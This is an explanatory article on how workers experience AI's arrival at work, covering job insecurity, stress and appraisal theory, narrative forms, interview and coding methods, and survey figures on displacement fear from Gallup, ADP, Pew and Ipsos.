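# How workers experience the arrival of AI: job insecurity, stress and the stories they tell

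## What job insecurity, work stress and workers' narratives are

Research on how workers experience artificial intelligence (AI) comes mostly from work psychology, with contributions from labour economics and sociology. It covers employees' fear of losing their jobs to AI, the effects of AI's arrival on their health, and their accounts of how their work has changed since. Some researchers ask thousands of employees fixed questions and count the answers. Others interview people at length and study how they tell their stories. Both groups take their terms from older research, most of it done decades before chatbots were used at work, and they do not always use those terms in the same way.

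AI tools are now common at work. As of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the polling company Gallup's page tracking AI at work. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports from a European Central Bank survey that the share of euro area workers who use AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, and that these workers use it about three days a week.

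### Job insecurity

Job insecurity is a worker's own perception that she may lose her job, or that the job may lose features she values. *From Synergy to Strain* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a survey study of Chinese employees who work alongside AI, likewise treats it as a subjective sense of uncertainty and concern about the job's stability and worth. The objective risk of dismissal depends instead on the employer's finances and plans, demand for the work and employment law, which the worker may know little about. A bookkeeper may worry that AI will take her job when her employer plans no cuts, and her friend at another firm may feel safe a week before the firm closes her department. A survey of job insecurity would correctly record the bookkeeper as insecure and the friend as secure.

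Cyprus Mail reports that European Central Bank economists found that fear of being replaced by AI increases when people think the wider labour market is getting worse. Workers with negative views of AI also expected higher unemployment and weaker growth in their own income. These associations don't establish what causes what. Someone who dreads AI may expect it to harm the economy, or a pessimistic person may expect the worst of both. A rise in displacement fear, the part of job insecurity that concerns losing one's job to AI or other automation, is therefore weak evidence on its own that AI has begun to replace people.

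Researchers divide job insecurity into quantitative and qualitative kinds, a division that Wang and Long (2025) also apply to AI in *The innovation paradox in human-AI symbiosis*. Quantitative insecurity concerns whether the job will continue. Qualitative insecurity concerns whether it will keep its status, pay growth and interesting tasks. An insurance claims handler may be quite sure of keeping her post and still expect software to take over the parts that require judgement, leaving her with routine checks. A poll that asks only whether she expects to lose her job will not record this insecurity. Li and colleagues include both job loss and a diminished role in their definition, so "job insecurity" in a study like theirs covers more than it does in a poll about layoffs.

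Psychologists distinguish cognitive job insecurity, the judgement that "I may lose my job", from affective job insecurity, which is worry about losing it. Gallup has asked American workers about each. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reports that in a February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees, 18% thought it "very" or "somewhat" likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that in a different Gallup survey, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the surveys differ in timing and wording, and "technology" is broader than "AI or automation". A worker can have one kind of insecurity without the other. A man a year from retirement may think it likely that his job will disappear and not mind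 much, while a single parent with a narrow specialism may worry every night about losing a job even if they put the chance at one in twenty.

### Stressors, appraisal and strain

In everyday speech, "stress" means both the pressure on a person and the harm it does. Psychologists call the pressure a stressor and the harm, such as exhaustion, anxiety or poor sleep, strain. Appraisal, the person's evaluation of what the pressure means for her, comes between the two. This account goes back to the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, who published its best-known version in 1984, and much of the current work on AI and employees is based on it. Li and colleagues summarize its central claim as being that strain comes from how people interpret objective conditions in light of their goals, roles and prospects, rather than directly from the conditions themselves.

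Liu, Gao and Yu (2026), in *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior*, apply the theory to AI tools. Put as a sequence, it runs roughly like this:

1. Something changes at work. An employer introduces an AI tool, say.
2. The worker makes a primary appraisal: is this a threat to me? She may find the change harmless. If she finds it stressful, she may see a challenge, with something to gain, or a threat, with something to lose.
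3. She makes a secondary appraisal: can I cope with it? Here she weighs her skills, time, savings, support from others and alternatives elsewhere.
4. She acts on the result. She might learn the tool, look for another job or keep her best tricks from her colleagues. If the threat persists and her means of coping fall short, strain follows.

Liu and colleagues describe the two appraisals as sequential, but Lazarus and Folkman regretted calling them "primary" and "secondary", because they had not meant to imply that one comes first or matters more. Someone who already knows she can cope may never see a threat. People also reappraise as they learn more, so a worker's view of a tool in its first week may be a poor predictor of her view after six months.

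In an invented example, a translation agency gives one of its translators an AI tool that drafts every text before she sees it. The European Commission (2025) reported that, in a survey of more than 70,000 EU workers, text-related tasks such as writing and translation were the most common uses of AI tools at work. The translator may think that the tool does in four seconds what she trained to do, and that the agency will soon want to pay her less per word. If she also has no savings, no other clients and no offer of training, this is a threat appraisal with poor prospects of coping. But she may see the tool as a help that spares her routine work such as washing-machine manuals if she has a second specialism in contract law, the agency has guaranteed her rates, and a colleague has shown her where the drafts tend to go wrong.

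The tool is the same in both versions, but the translator's circumstances differ. Savings, guaranteed rates and helpful colleagues are facts about her situation, so Lazarus and Folkman's account does not imply that strain is all in the worker's head or that a better attitude would cure it. If the agency really does plan to cut her pay, the translator who sees a threat has understood her situation better than one who does not.

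Liu and colleagues stress that the same person can appraise one event as a challenge in one respect and a threat in another. They connect this with the difference between augmentation, where AI works with a person on a task, and automation, where it does the task for them. In their survey of 428 knowledge workers in Shanghai, those who used generative AI more reported both sharing more knowledge with colleagues and deliberately hiding more of it, although the link with sharing was much stronger. In their statistical model, AI use was linked to sharing through workers' confidence in their own abilities, and to hiding through job insecurity. Li and colleagues surveyed 348 employees of knowledge-intensive Chinese firms and found that those who collaborated more closely with AI reported more job insecurity, but this link was weaker among employees who trusted the AI. Both studies used questionnaires,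 so their results are consistent with the theory but don't show that the tools caused the feelings.

Li and colleagues call job insecurity a threat appraisal in one place and a typical stressor in another. The two descriptions are compatible because they can apply to the same worker at different times. She first appraises the new tool as a threat and comes to believe that her job is unsafe. That belief then persists and becomes a source of pressure itself. Job insecurity is not strain in either role, since a person can think her job unsafe and still sleep well. Researchers therefore have to measure how often insecurity and burnout occur together.

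### The job demands-resources model

The job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues introduced in 2001, starts from the job rather than from a person facing an event, as Lazarus and Folkman do. It divides the features of any job into demands and resources. Demands require sustained physical or mental effort, such as time pressure or uncertainty about one's employment. Resources make that effort less draining or help the worker develop, such as support from the organisation or control over how to do the work.

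Wang and Long describe two processes. Demands that stay high without enough resources to meet them wear workers down, and the chronic stress damages their health. When resources are plentiful, workers become more engaged and less prone to burnout. Both processes can happen at once, so a job can be both exhausting and absorbing, and a finding that AI makes people more engaged would not rule out that it also tires them.

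AI can belong to both groups. For the translator, a usable first draft is a resource because it saves her hours of typing. It also creates demands, because she has to find errors in prose that reads smoothly and the agency may double her daily word count. Wang and Long examined both sides in a study of 250 professionals in China, collecting data twice, three months apart. They report that adopting AI strengthened people's sense that they ought to improve how things are done, which encouraged new ideas, but also raised job insecurity, which discouraged them. Among people who engaged in "task crafting", adjusting their own tasks and methods, the encouraging effect was stronger and the discouraging effect weaker. Three months is a short time to judge such a change, but the result suggests that a worker's say over her tasks affects whether AI is more of a resource or a demand for her.

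Technostress is strain caused by having to use or keep up with technology at work. It is narrower than strain in general and distinct from fear for one's job. If the agency changes its software three times in a year, the translator may suffer technostress without ever doubting that she will keep working. Displacement fear can also occur without technostress, as when an illustrator who has never opened an AI tool is certain that such tools will end her career. Researchers often separate the two less sharply. Wang and Long, for instance, list anxiety about replacement by AI as one of the routes to technostress, alongside time pressure. When a questionnaire mixes the two, a high score could come from overload or from displacement fear, and readers can tell which only by looking at the individual questions.

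### Progressive, stability and regressive narratives

Questionnaires can capture insecurity and strain as scores, but a story also has a shape. The usual terms for that shape come from the American social psychologists Kenneth and Mary Gergen. Their *Narrative And The Self As Relationship* (1988) examined how people tell stories about themselves and what they use these stories for.

On their account, a story about oneself needs an endpoint that matters to the teller, such as mastering a craft or providing for a family. The teller picks out events that bear on this endpoint, links them, and evaluates each moment as better or worse than the one before. This evaluation gives the story its direction. "The tool came in March, the rates changed in June, Petra left in September" puts events in order but has no direction, because the speaker has not said whether any of them was good or bad. In a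 progressive narrative, the teller's situation gets better over time by their own evaluation. In a regressive narrative it gets worse, and in a stability narrative it stays much the same. A stability narrative can therefore be about a job that has always been miserable.

The translator could tell any of the three stories about the same year. Suppose the tool arrived in spring, her rate per word fell in summer, and by autumn she spent most of her time checking machine drafts of contracts. If she cares most about expertise, she might say she got away from the manuals and into work that needs legal knowledge. If she cares most about the pleasure of writing, she might say she now corrects text instead of writing it. If she cares most about responsibility for the final text, she might say little has changed, since the agency brings in new software every few years and her name still goes on the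 translation.

Longer stories combine these pieces. In the Gergens' scheme, a rise followed by a steep fall is a tragedy, and a fall followed by a recovery is a comedy. Both end in a clear direction, whereas an ambivalent account contains improvement and decline without settling on either. Researchers who sort interview transcripts by form need a rule for handling such accounts.

An attitude score records how favourably a worker views AI, while a narrative describes whether things are getting better or worse for that worker. Cyprus Mail reports that the share of euro area workers with a positive view of AI slipped from 43% to 41% over the past year. This figure describes a population and does not show that any particular worker would tell a story of decline. A worker's view of AI does not determine which story they tell. A well-paid lawyer whose days have become a little duller may tell a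 regressive story but still rate AI favourably, and a call-centre worker who dislikes AI may tell a progressive story because it got her off the night shift. Strain does not determine the story either, since people often present an exhausting year as necessary for getting ahead.

A narrative is also a poor record of events. Tellers leave things out, and they choose what to include with hindsight. If the translator loses her contract next year, the spring when the tool arrived will become the beginning of the end in her story, although nothing about that spring has changed. Stories also depend on the listener. Gergen and Gergen argue that stories of the self are products of social interchange and do not fundamentally belong to the individual. The translator may talk to her manager about what she has learned and to her husband about the rates, without lying to either. The Gergens go much further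 and conclude that "the individual self has all but vanished into the world of relationship", but one can use their three forms of narrative without accepting that conclusion. Even the more modest claim, that stories depend on the listener, limits what interviews can prove. If most workers in a study tell progressive stories, that is evidence of how they make sense of the change when an interviewer asks, but one would have to check payslips and rotas to find out whether their pay or hours improved.

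## How interviewers elicit workers' stories and how researchers classify them

A worker's story may depend partly on who is listening, so how researchers found her and what they asked her are part of the evidence. *How, When and Why Is Job Insecurity Associated with Customer Orientation* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) is a useful example because it includes every question the researchers asked. They began with a survey at four five-star hotels in one Chinese tourism city. Employees who felt less secure in their jobs reported, a month later, less engagement in their work and less interest in looking after customers. The correlation between insecurity and customer care was −0.31, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one. In their statistical model, lower engagement accounted for part of this link. The rest appeared only among women with average or below-average time in the industry. The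 researchers call this difference suggestive because it explained about 1% of the variation in customer care.

The survey could not show how fear of losing a job leads an employee to wonder why they should bother, so the researchers interviewed twelve other people from the same hotels. A front-desk agent with a year in the industry said that when she thought about her uncertain future, she wondered why she should step forward to help customers. A supervisor with seven years' experience said good service had become a habit that insecurity would not easily change.

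### From recruiting to coding

Nobody has a list of all the workers whose jobs AI has changed, so interviewers cannot draw names at random. They may pick people who know the subject first-hand (purposive sampling), ask each interviewee to suggest the next (snowball sampling) or talk to whoever is available (convenience sampling), as the hotel researchers did. In *To digitalize or not*, a case study of one company, researchers looked for the employees responsible for digitalising production planning and used referrals from one to find another.

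Each of these ways of recruiting misses some workers. Workers tend to recommend colleagues they get on with, who may think as they do, and researchers who recruit inside a workplace will not meet anyone who has already lost a job there. For *Striving for the Ideal*, Keränen, Järvensivu and Horppu (2025) studied Finnish shop and restaurant workers with disabilities. They wrote to 32 people who had said in an earlier survey that they were willing to talk, interviewed 11 of them and analysed the interviews with the 9 who mentioned a health problem that affected their work. For *AI and the Future of Work*, a student project at Columbia University, De Leon, Griffin and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 40 workers in healthcare, media, entertainment and education, but had trouble reaching entry-level and administrative staff, whom they consider especially exposed to automation.

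In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a guide, a list of prepared questions, but may depart from it to follow up an answer. The nine questions in the hotel guide start with how long people have worked in hotels and whether they like their job, move on to customers, and only then turn to job insecurity. An interviewer who wants a narrative opens with a request that calls for a long answer, such as "Tell me about your work since the new system came in, starting wherever you like." The German sociologist Fritz Schütze, who developed this kind of interview in the 1970s, wanted interviewers to save their questions until the person had finished the story.

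Good interviewers follow up by asking about events ("What happened after that?") or how the teller evaluates them ("How was that for you?"). An interviewer who asks "That must have been stressful?" supplies the evaluation for the teller and steers the story. In an AI-led interview, a language model has to make these choices.

Someone then types out the recording word for word. Keränen and colleagues got 201 pages of transcript from eleven interviews of about an hour each, and checked the pages against the recordings. They also analysed laughter and intonation, because these can change the meaning of a sentence like "I'm thrilled with the new system". The hotel interviews were in Chinese, so one researcher translated the transcripts into English and a second translated them back into Chinese to catch errors.

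Coding means attaching short labels to passages. Liu, Liu and Wei took some codes from their hypotheses, such as "job insecurity as a hindrance stressor", and drew others from what people said, such as "labor shortage as a buffer". Researchers who start with codes risk finding only what they expected. The team therefore looked for cases that did not fit, and found three hotel employees with little or no worry about their jobs. One, a general manager's assistant, thought employers had more to fear because they could not find enough staff.

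Two people should code at least some of the transcripts separately. The hotel researchers did this with the first three, talked through their differences and coded the rest with the scheme they had agreed on. Other teams report a figure for agreement, often Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 50 stories into "progressive" and "other". Each calls 40 of them progressive, and they agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. If each had labeled a random 80% of the stories progressive, they would be expected to agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is poor even though 80% agreement sounds high. The correction matters most when coders put nearly all the stories in the same category.

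Interviewers usually stop at saturation, when further interviews bring no new codes. Liu, Liu and Wei kept a log and stopped after interviews 10, 11 and 12 produced no new codes. This rule can miss fairly common views. If one employee in ten holds a view that nobody has voiced yet, there is a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that none of the next three interviewees will hold it, even if they are picked at random.

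### Four ways of asking for a story

For a work history, the interviewer asks about a person's whole working life, or at least her years with the firm. The translator from the earlier example might begin with her degree and mention the AI tool only after describing a merger and a move to another city. How much she says about the tool suggests how important it is to her, because nobody has told her that it matters. The drawback is that hindsight can change how she describes past events, especially in a long history.

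In the critical incident technique, which the American psychologist John Flanagan set out in 1954, the interviewer asks about one occasion that went notably well or badly, including what led up to it, what the person did and what came of it. The translator might describe the evening she noticed that a machine-drafted contract was missing a "not". General questions rarely bring out such detail. But the technique will tend to miss stability narratives, because a year in which little happened contains no critical incident.

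An interviewer can also ask the translator to draw her situation as a line, with time running from left to right and better or worse running up and down. Kenneth and Mary Gergen drew their narrative forms this way. The worker decides the direction herself, which spares the coder some guesswork. But with a single line, she has to combine changes that went in opposite directions. If her work became more interesting while her rates fell, she might draw a flat line that looks like stability. Two lines, one for interest and one for pay, would show that her account is ambivalent.

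In the last technique, workers write about an imagined future. Wallin, Nokelainen and Kira (2022), in *From Thriving Developers to Stagnant Self-Doubters*, had Finnish government workers write short stories about digitalised work, each starting from a positive or negative opening supplied by the researchers. The 81 workers wrote 101 stories, from which the researchers drew four types of worker, including the two in their title. The numbers of happy and unhappy stories mostly reflect the openings supplied, but the stories can show how people think either outcome could come about, for example because new technology suits or clashes with the kind of professional they want to be.

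### What the question does to the answer

The hotel study's interview guide does not mention AI, but four of the twelve interviewees mention robots in the published quotations. A restaurant server said that robots now delivered the meals he used to carry. A bellman had noticed the same robots but thought that machines would not replace him any time soon, and a telephone operator felt safe because robots make so many mistakes. Since nobody had raised the subject, these workers evidently connected automation with their job security.

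The interview questions partly prompted their remarks. One question in the guide is whether the person's job or career is "under any threat", which invites them to name threats. The next, about what contributes to "your job insecurity", assumes there is some. An employee who was glad to stop carrying trays would have had little opportunity to say so.

In *AI Narratives*, Hammerschmidt, Passlack and colleagues (2024) ran an online survey with nine open questions. They told participants beforehand that it was about AI assistants, and one question asked how their profession "is or might be changing through AI". Prompting people this way gets an opinion from everyone and makes the answers easier to compare. But it cannot show whether AI matters to them as much as pay or a bad manager does, since someone who hadn't thought about AI for weeks would still have to write about it. The phrase "is or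 might be" also lets one person report an experience and another make a forecast.

Whether a question is about the past or the future can change the story a worker tells. De Leon and colleagues surveyed more than 80 workers but did not aim for a representative sample. When asked about their workload so far, 46% said that AI had somewhat decreased it, while 17% said that it had significantly increased it. When asked about automation, most thought that AI could do 40–60% of their daily work. A worker who says that AI has reduced her workload and could do about half of her job might, without changing her mind, tell a progressive story about the past year and a regressive one about the next five.

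Who arranges an interview or survey can also affect what workers say. For the hotel survey, the hotels' human resources departments emailed the link to all full-time staff. The researchers promised confidentiality, but an employee may still wonder who will see her answers and present herself as adaptable. Cues that lead participants to say what they think is expected of them are known as demand characteristics. A worker whom a union has put forward may instead dwell on the damage. None of these studies compared interviews that an employer arranged with interviews that it did not, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some hotel interviewees admitted to holding back on service, which employees would be unlikely to tell their employer, so the effect cannot have silenced everyone there.

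### One transcript, coded for topics and for direction

Thematic analysis asks which topics occur in a set of interviews. Narrative analysis, in the sense that matters here, asks in which direction each story goes. The following extract is invented. The speaker is a payroll clerk:

> "They brought the AI in last January. It does the pay runs now, and I check the ones it flags. Two people left and nobody replaced them. I am worried, so I am retraining. I do employment law on Thursdays and my manager lets me off early for it. I'd never have done that before. Ask me again in a year."

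| Passage | Topic | Better or worse, by her own account |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does the pay runs, she checks the flagged ones | Change in tasks | She does not say |
| Two people left and nobody replaced them | Staffing | She does not say, though a coder may assume "worse" |
| "I am worried" | Displacement fear | Worse |
| "so I am retraining" | Learning | Unclear |
| Her manager lets her off early | Employer support | Probably better |
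| "I'd never have done that before" | Learning | Probably better |
| "Ask me again in a year" | Uncertainty | Open |

A researcher doing a thematic analysis mostly needs the middle column. She would group the clerk's remark about retraining with everyone else's remarks about learning and look for patterns. Two coders would probably agree on most of these labels.

The right-hand column is harder to code, and "I am worried, so I am retraining" is the hardest part of it. The word "so" shows that the worry caused the retraining, but not whether the retraining is good news. If the clerk wants above all to stay in payroll, retraining is a sign of how bad things have become, and the story is regressive. If she wants a career with better prospects, the worry was the push she needed, and the story is progressive. A coder will call the account ambivalent if the clerk seems to mean both and not to have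 settled on either.

Small changes in wording would change how a story is classified. "I was worried, so I'm retraining" puts the fear in the past, while "I'm retraining, but I'm worried" ends with it. If people like to finish with what they are doing about a problem, a team that codes each story by its last clear evaluation will count more progressive narratives than a team that requires the teller to say outright that things have improved. Researchers should publish such a rule, since it can change the totals even when workers say the same things. It would have been better still for the interviewer to ask the clerk whether she was pleased about the course.

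The restaurant server in the hotel study said nearly the same thing as the clerk. He expected robots to take over more of his tasks, which was why he liked "rotation opportunities to learn more skills", and he wanted to stay in the industry for life. The researchers classified this under a theme about commitment, in which people who care more about the industry may feel less secure in it. That thematic reading is reasonable, but it leaves open whether he thinks his situation is getting better or worse.

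Thematic analysis can also split one person's account across several themes. One theme includes the front-desk supervisor's comment that insecurity would not easily affect her service, another that she gets less absorbed in her work when she worries, and a third that she often thinks about how to avoid being replaced by robots. Together, these comments might form an ambivalent account, but the table of themes lists them separately. Narrative types can also overlap within individual accounts, as Keränen and colleagues found when they sorted their interviews into three types.

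Hammerschmidt and colleagues classified 118 of their 151 participants (78%) as ambivalent about AI, 23 as positive and 10 as negative. They based these groups on a questionnaire about emotional attitudes, and only afterwards compared what the groups had written. They also use "narrative" for any expressed perception of AI, whether or not anything in it changes over time, which is broader than the sense used here. The 78% is therefore the share of participants with ambivalent attitudes, not the share who told ambivalent stories.

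The written answers also varied with their subject. When people wrote about AI's performance, the researchers coded 80% of the answers as hopeful and 4% as fearful. When people wrote about trust, 60% of the answers were fearful. Participants who scored high on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI well, more often weighed benefits against drawbacks, while those with low scores voiced more fears, including that AI would replace human workers. The survey's percentages are a poor guide to workers in 2026 because it dates from February 2023 and the researchers excluded people who had no experience of AI assistants or little awareness of AI.

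### How far workers repeat public stories

People draw on familiar plots and roles when they tell their stories. Keränen and colleagues call these "cultural model stories". In their interviews the main one was the ideal worker, who is capable, flexible and manages on her own. Interviewees typically played down their disability and stressed their good attitude. Similarly, a worker who tells an interviewer about her retraining may be reporting what she does, showing that she is someone who copes, or both.

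Newspapers offer ready-made stories about AI. In *Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers coded 485 articles on the future of work published in the Belgian press from 2015 to 2021. They found seven narratives, often several in one article. They then asked 570 people how much they believed each narrative, from 1 ("No, I can't see this happening") to 5 (yes, and faster than people think).

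| Narrative | What it predicts | Articles (of 485) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataism | Algorithms and data come to run social and political life | 276 | 2.98 |
| Exterminism | The rich hoard resources and abandon people of no economic use | 235 | 3.63 |
| Reskilling and upskilling | Workers keep learning as old skills go out of date | 220 | 4.16 |
| Augmentation | People and computers make each other more capable | 175 | 4.04 |
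| Singularity | AI surpasses human intelligence | 171 | 1.99 |
| Job destruction | Automation causes mass unemployment | 107 | 2.77 |
| Work deintensification | People need to work less and have more leisure | 61 | 2.64 |

The same four narratives lead both rankings, but the two gloomy ones come first in the press and the two hopeful ones in the survey. Dries and colleagues tentatively conclude that people's beliefs follow the press but lean more towards optimism. The rating scale makes this less certain, because it mixes whether something will happen with how soon. A respondent who is sure that mass unemployment will come in the distant future gives it a 3, while retraining easily gets a 4 because it is already common.

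The researchers also coded whether an article presented a development as good or bad separately from whether its outlook was positive. Of the 107 articles on job destruction, 103 presented it as bad, but 61 had a positive outlook, often because the speaker expected new jobs to replace the old ones. Counting only topics would classify those 61 as stories about mass unemployment, just as it would classify the payroll clerk under displacement fear.

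The 570 respondents were technology experts, writers and journalists, economists and labour market experts, policymakers and a group of "engaged citizens", not a sample of workers. Their belief in job destruction was at least as closely related to their general optimism (a correlation of −0.22) as to the automation risk of their own jobs (only 0.15).

De Leon and colleagues came closer to comparing press coverage with workers' views. Of 148 articles from August 2025 to March 2026, 69 treated AI mainly as a replacement for people, and another 40 mixed replacement with augmentation. Most of the articles (117) quoted no affected workers. In the team's own small survey, 70% of respondents were somewhat or very optimistic about AI at work. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the team searched for articles by pairing AI terms with labour terms that included "job loss" and "workforce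 reduction", which favours stories about replacement. The survey results also can't be generalised beyond the people who answered.

Other studies also find that workers' accounts differ from the public story. *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (2023) reports on workshops in three US cities with 54 people from seven industries. Most expected AI to do menial work under human review, and they generally did not foresee the upheaval the media were projecting. AI has become much more capable since then. *The impact of digitalization and organizational changes on older workers' insecurity* draws on interviews with finance employees aged 50 and over in Sweden and Czechia. Employees in both countries described digitalisation in very similar terms, as if from a shared script. But in their own experience, it had brought more work at a faster pace, contrary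 to the common assumption that digital tools reduce workloads.

Workers seem to take some of their topics and phrases from public debate without always accepting its conclusion about their own jobs. In interviews by De Leon and colleagues, journalists and entertainment workers expressed more concern than healthcare workers did. The researchers connect this with both how much public discussion people encounter and how much change they can see around them, but the interviews cannot separate the two.

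### What interviews can establish

A few interviews can show that an experience exists and how the person reasons about it. In the hotel interviews, the front-desk agent felt insecure but said she did not work harder to keep her job, because she saw no return on the extra effort. Her account shows that insecurity does not always make employees work harder. Interviewees also cited the shortage of staff as a reason for feeling safe, which the researchers had not hypothesized. A questionnaire can measure such a reason only if its designers have already thought of it.

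Interviews of this size cannot show how common an experience is. Three of the twelve hotel employees (25%) had little or no worry about their jobs. Even if the researchers had drawn the twelve at random, the true share among all staff could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5% and 57%. They used convenience sampling, so the uncertainty is even greater.

*Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a gap between how knowledge workers talk about AI and how they deal with it in practice. A lawyer might call a chatbot "just a tool" but not send a difficult email until it has approved the tone. Watching her work might reveal this even if more interviews did not. For the factory case studies in *Digitized Industrial Work*, researchers interviewed affected employees, spoke to 55 company experts and carried out 15 workplace observations. They compared the jobs with similar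 work that had not been digitalised, and with their institute's findings from the 1980s and 1990s, to judge whether the new technology had caused the changes.

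## The view that workers mainly experience AI as a threat

This view holds that most workers see AI mainly as something that may take their job or make it worth less, even if it also helps them. The best support comes from large surveys. Pollsters who ask a new random sample the same question every year or two can show how common fear is and whether it is growing, which interviews with a dozen volunteers cannot do.

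### Gallup's two trend questions

Most Augusts, Gallup telephones a random sample of American adults and asks those with jobs whether they are worried about each of several possible setbacks "happening to you, personally, in the near future". The list includes layoffs, lower wages and, since 2017, the possibility "that your job will become obsolete because of technology".

In Gallup's early results for the technology question, 13% of workers were worried in 2017, 15% in 2018, 17% in 2019, 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023 (Gallup, 2023). The share rose from 20% in 2025 to 27% in August 2026, according to Saad. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026) reports that this is the highest figure since Gallup began asking.

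Gallup (2026) interviewed 507 employed adults for the latest figure. With samples of roughly that size, chance alone can move the result by about six points from one survey to the next, so the dip from 22% to 20% may not reflect a real change. The rise since 2025 only just exceeds what chance could produce, but the twelve-point rise since 2021 is well beyond it.

Gallup asks about "technology" in general, but one sign that AI is behind the increase in worry is that nearly all of it since 2021 has come from college graduates, many of whom work with text, figures or code, as chatbots do. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* found that between 2021 and 2023 the share of workers with this fear rose from 8% to 20% among graduates and stayed at about 24% among other workers. Astro Awani reports that by 2026 it was 29% among graduates and 25% among the rest.

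Worry about the other setbacks on the list did not rise significantly between 2021 and 2023. European Central Bank economists found that people fear replacement by AI more when they expect the labour market to get worse, but general gloom about the economy should also have made workers more worried about layoffs and pay cuts.

Worry also varies with age and income. In 2026, more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over. In 2023, 36% of workers with household incomes below $50,000 were worried, compared with 17% of those with at least $100,000, although the low-income group contained only 80 people. The income difference fits Lazarus and Folkman's account of appraisal, since people with savings have more ways to cope with losing a job.

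The 27% of American workers who now worry that technology will make their job obsolete is about the same as the share who told Gallup in the summer of 2020, a few months into the pandemic, that they worried about being laid off. Worry about layoffs had been slightly higher in 2009, during the financial crisis, when it reached 31%, up from 15% in 2008.

In its quarterly workforce surveys, Gallup instead asks employees how likely they think it is that new technology, automation, robots or AI will eliminate their current job within five years. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, report that the share who answered "very" or "somewhat" likely rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in February 2026. This rise is smaller than the one in the telephone poll, but it is less likely to be due to chance, because the 2026 figure comes from 23,717 employees and has a margin of error of 0.9 points.

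Few of these employees seem close to certain. Makridis (2026) reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that in most of Gallup's survey waves between 2023 and early 2026, only about 3% to 4% of workers thought it "very likely" that they would lose their job this way. If early 2026 was typical, about four in five of the 18% answered "somewhat likely".

### ADP, Pew and Ipsos

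In late summer 2025, the payroll company ADP asked more than 39,000 workers in 36 countries whether they agreed that their job was safe from elimination. Only 22% strongly agreed, according to *Workers around the world are scared* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share was 38% in Nigeria, 28% in the United States and 5% in Japan, and it rose with rank, from 18% among employees who manage nobody to 35% among top executives. ADP's *Only one in four UK workers feel confident their job is safe* (2026) reports that no country had a majority who felt confident of their job security. Hayes and Northup (2026) note in *Job insecurity* that worldwide unemployment was at its lowest level in decades, so it was not the obvious reason for these fears.

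Lichtenberg blames AI, but the statement workers rated does not mention AI. A merger, a temporary contract or a new boss could also keep someone from agreeing strongly. Nearly two-thirds of top executives did not strongly agree either. The Japanese figure may also partly reflect how people use rating scales, because Japanese respondents tend to choose extreme answers less often than Americans do.

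ADP's survey is therefore a poor measure of displacement fear. It does indirectly support the view that workers experience AI as a threat, because it shows that few of those now encountering AI felt fully secure to begin with. Jay Caldwell, ADP's chief talent officer, considers it very risky that AI is entering an anxious workforce. Someone who already doubts her employer's intentions has more reason to see a new tool as a threat. But the survey also found some hope, especially among younger workers. 20% of those aged 18 to 26 strongly agreed that AI would have a positive effect on their job in the next year, against 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Younger workers are also more worried in Gallup's American poll, so the same group can be both more fearful and more hopeful than others.

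Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a separate Pew survey in 2024, 52% of American workers said they were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace, more than said they were hopeful. The 2024 figure is more relevant here because it is about workers and their workplaces, but it predates much of the recent spread of AI at work. It also covers more than fear of displacement, since a worker may worry about surveillance or about having to correct a machine's mistakes.

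*American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a survey by the polling company Ipsos for the progressive policy group Groundwork Collaborative, found that two-thirds of workers expected AI to make the worker experience worse. According to Young and Mendez's *What workers are saying about AI*, workers were asked to choose between AI making things worse, by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers, and making things better, by saving time on repetitive tasks and helping with harder ones. Workers who expected some of each had no obvious answer. Young and Mendez also report that a clear majority of workers expected AI to affect their work, but only 6% of all workers and 7% of white-collar workers thought it would replace their own job.

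### Why the shares run from 3% to 78%

A writer could quote the 6% as evidence that workers are calm about AI, or the 78% who did not strongly agree that their job was safe as evidence that they are terrified. The table lists these figures with the others, including one from a Fox News poll that O'Brien and Sanders describe. Quotation marks show wording as published.

| What people were asked about | Who answered, and when | Share |
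|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" to lose their job within five years to new technology, automation or AI (Makridis) | US workers, most Gallup waves from 2023 to early 2026 | 3–4% |
| AI "will replace their job" (Young and Mendez) | US workers; Ipsos gives no date | 6% |
| "Very" or "somewhat" likely to lose their job within five years to "new technology, automation, robots or AI" (O'Brien and Sanders) | 23,717 US employees, February 2026 | 18% |
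| Worried "that your job will become obsolete because of technology" (Gallup) | 507 employed US adults, August 2026 | 27% |
| Concerned that AI could eliminate their current job (Fox News) | Employed US voters, March 2026 | About 30% |
| Worried about the future use of AI in the workplace (Pew) | US workers, 2024 | 52% |
| AI will make the worker experience worse (Ipsos) | US workers, published August 2026 | About 67% |
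| AI will lead to "fewer jobs" in the US over the next 20 years (Pew) | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | 71% |
| Did not strongly agree that their job was safe from elimination (ADP) | Over 39,000 workers in 36 countries, late summer 2025 | 78% |

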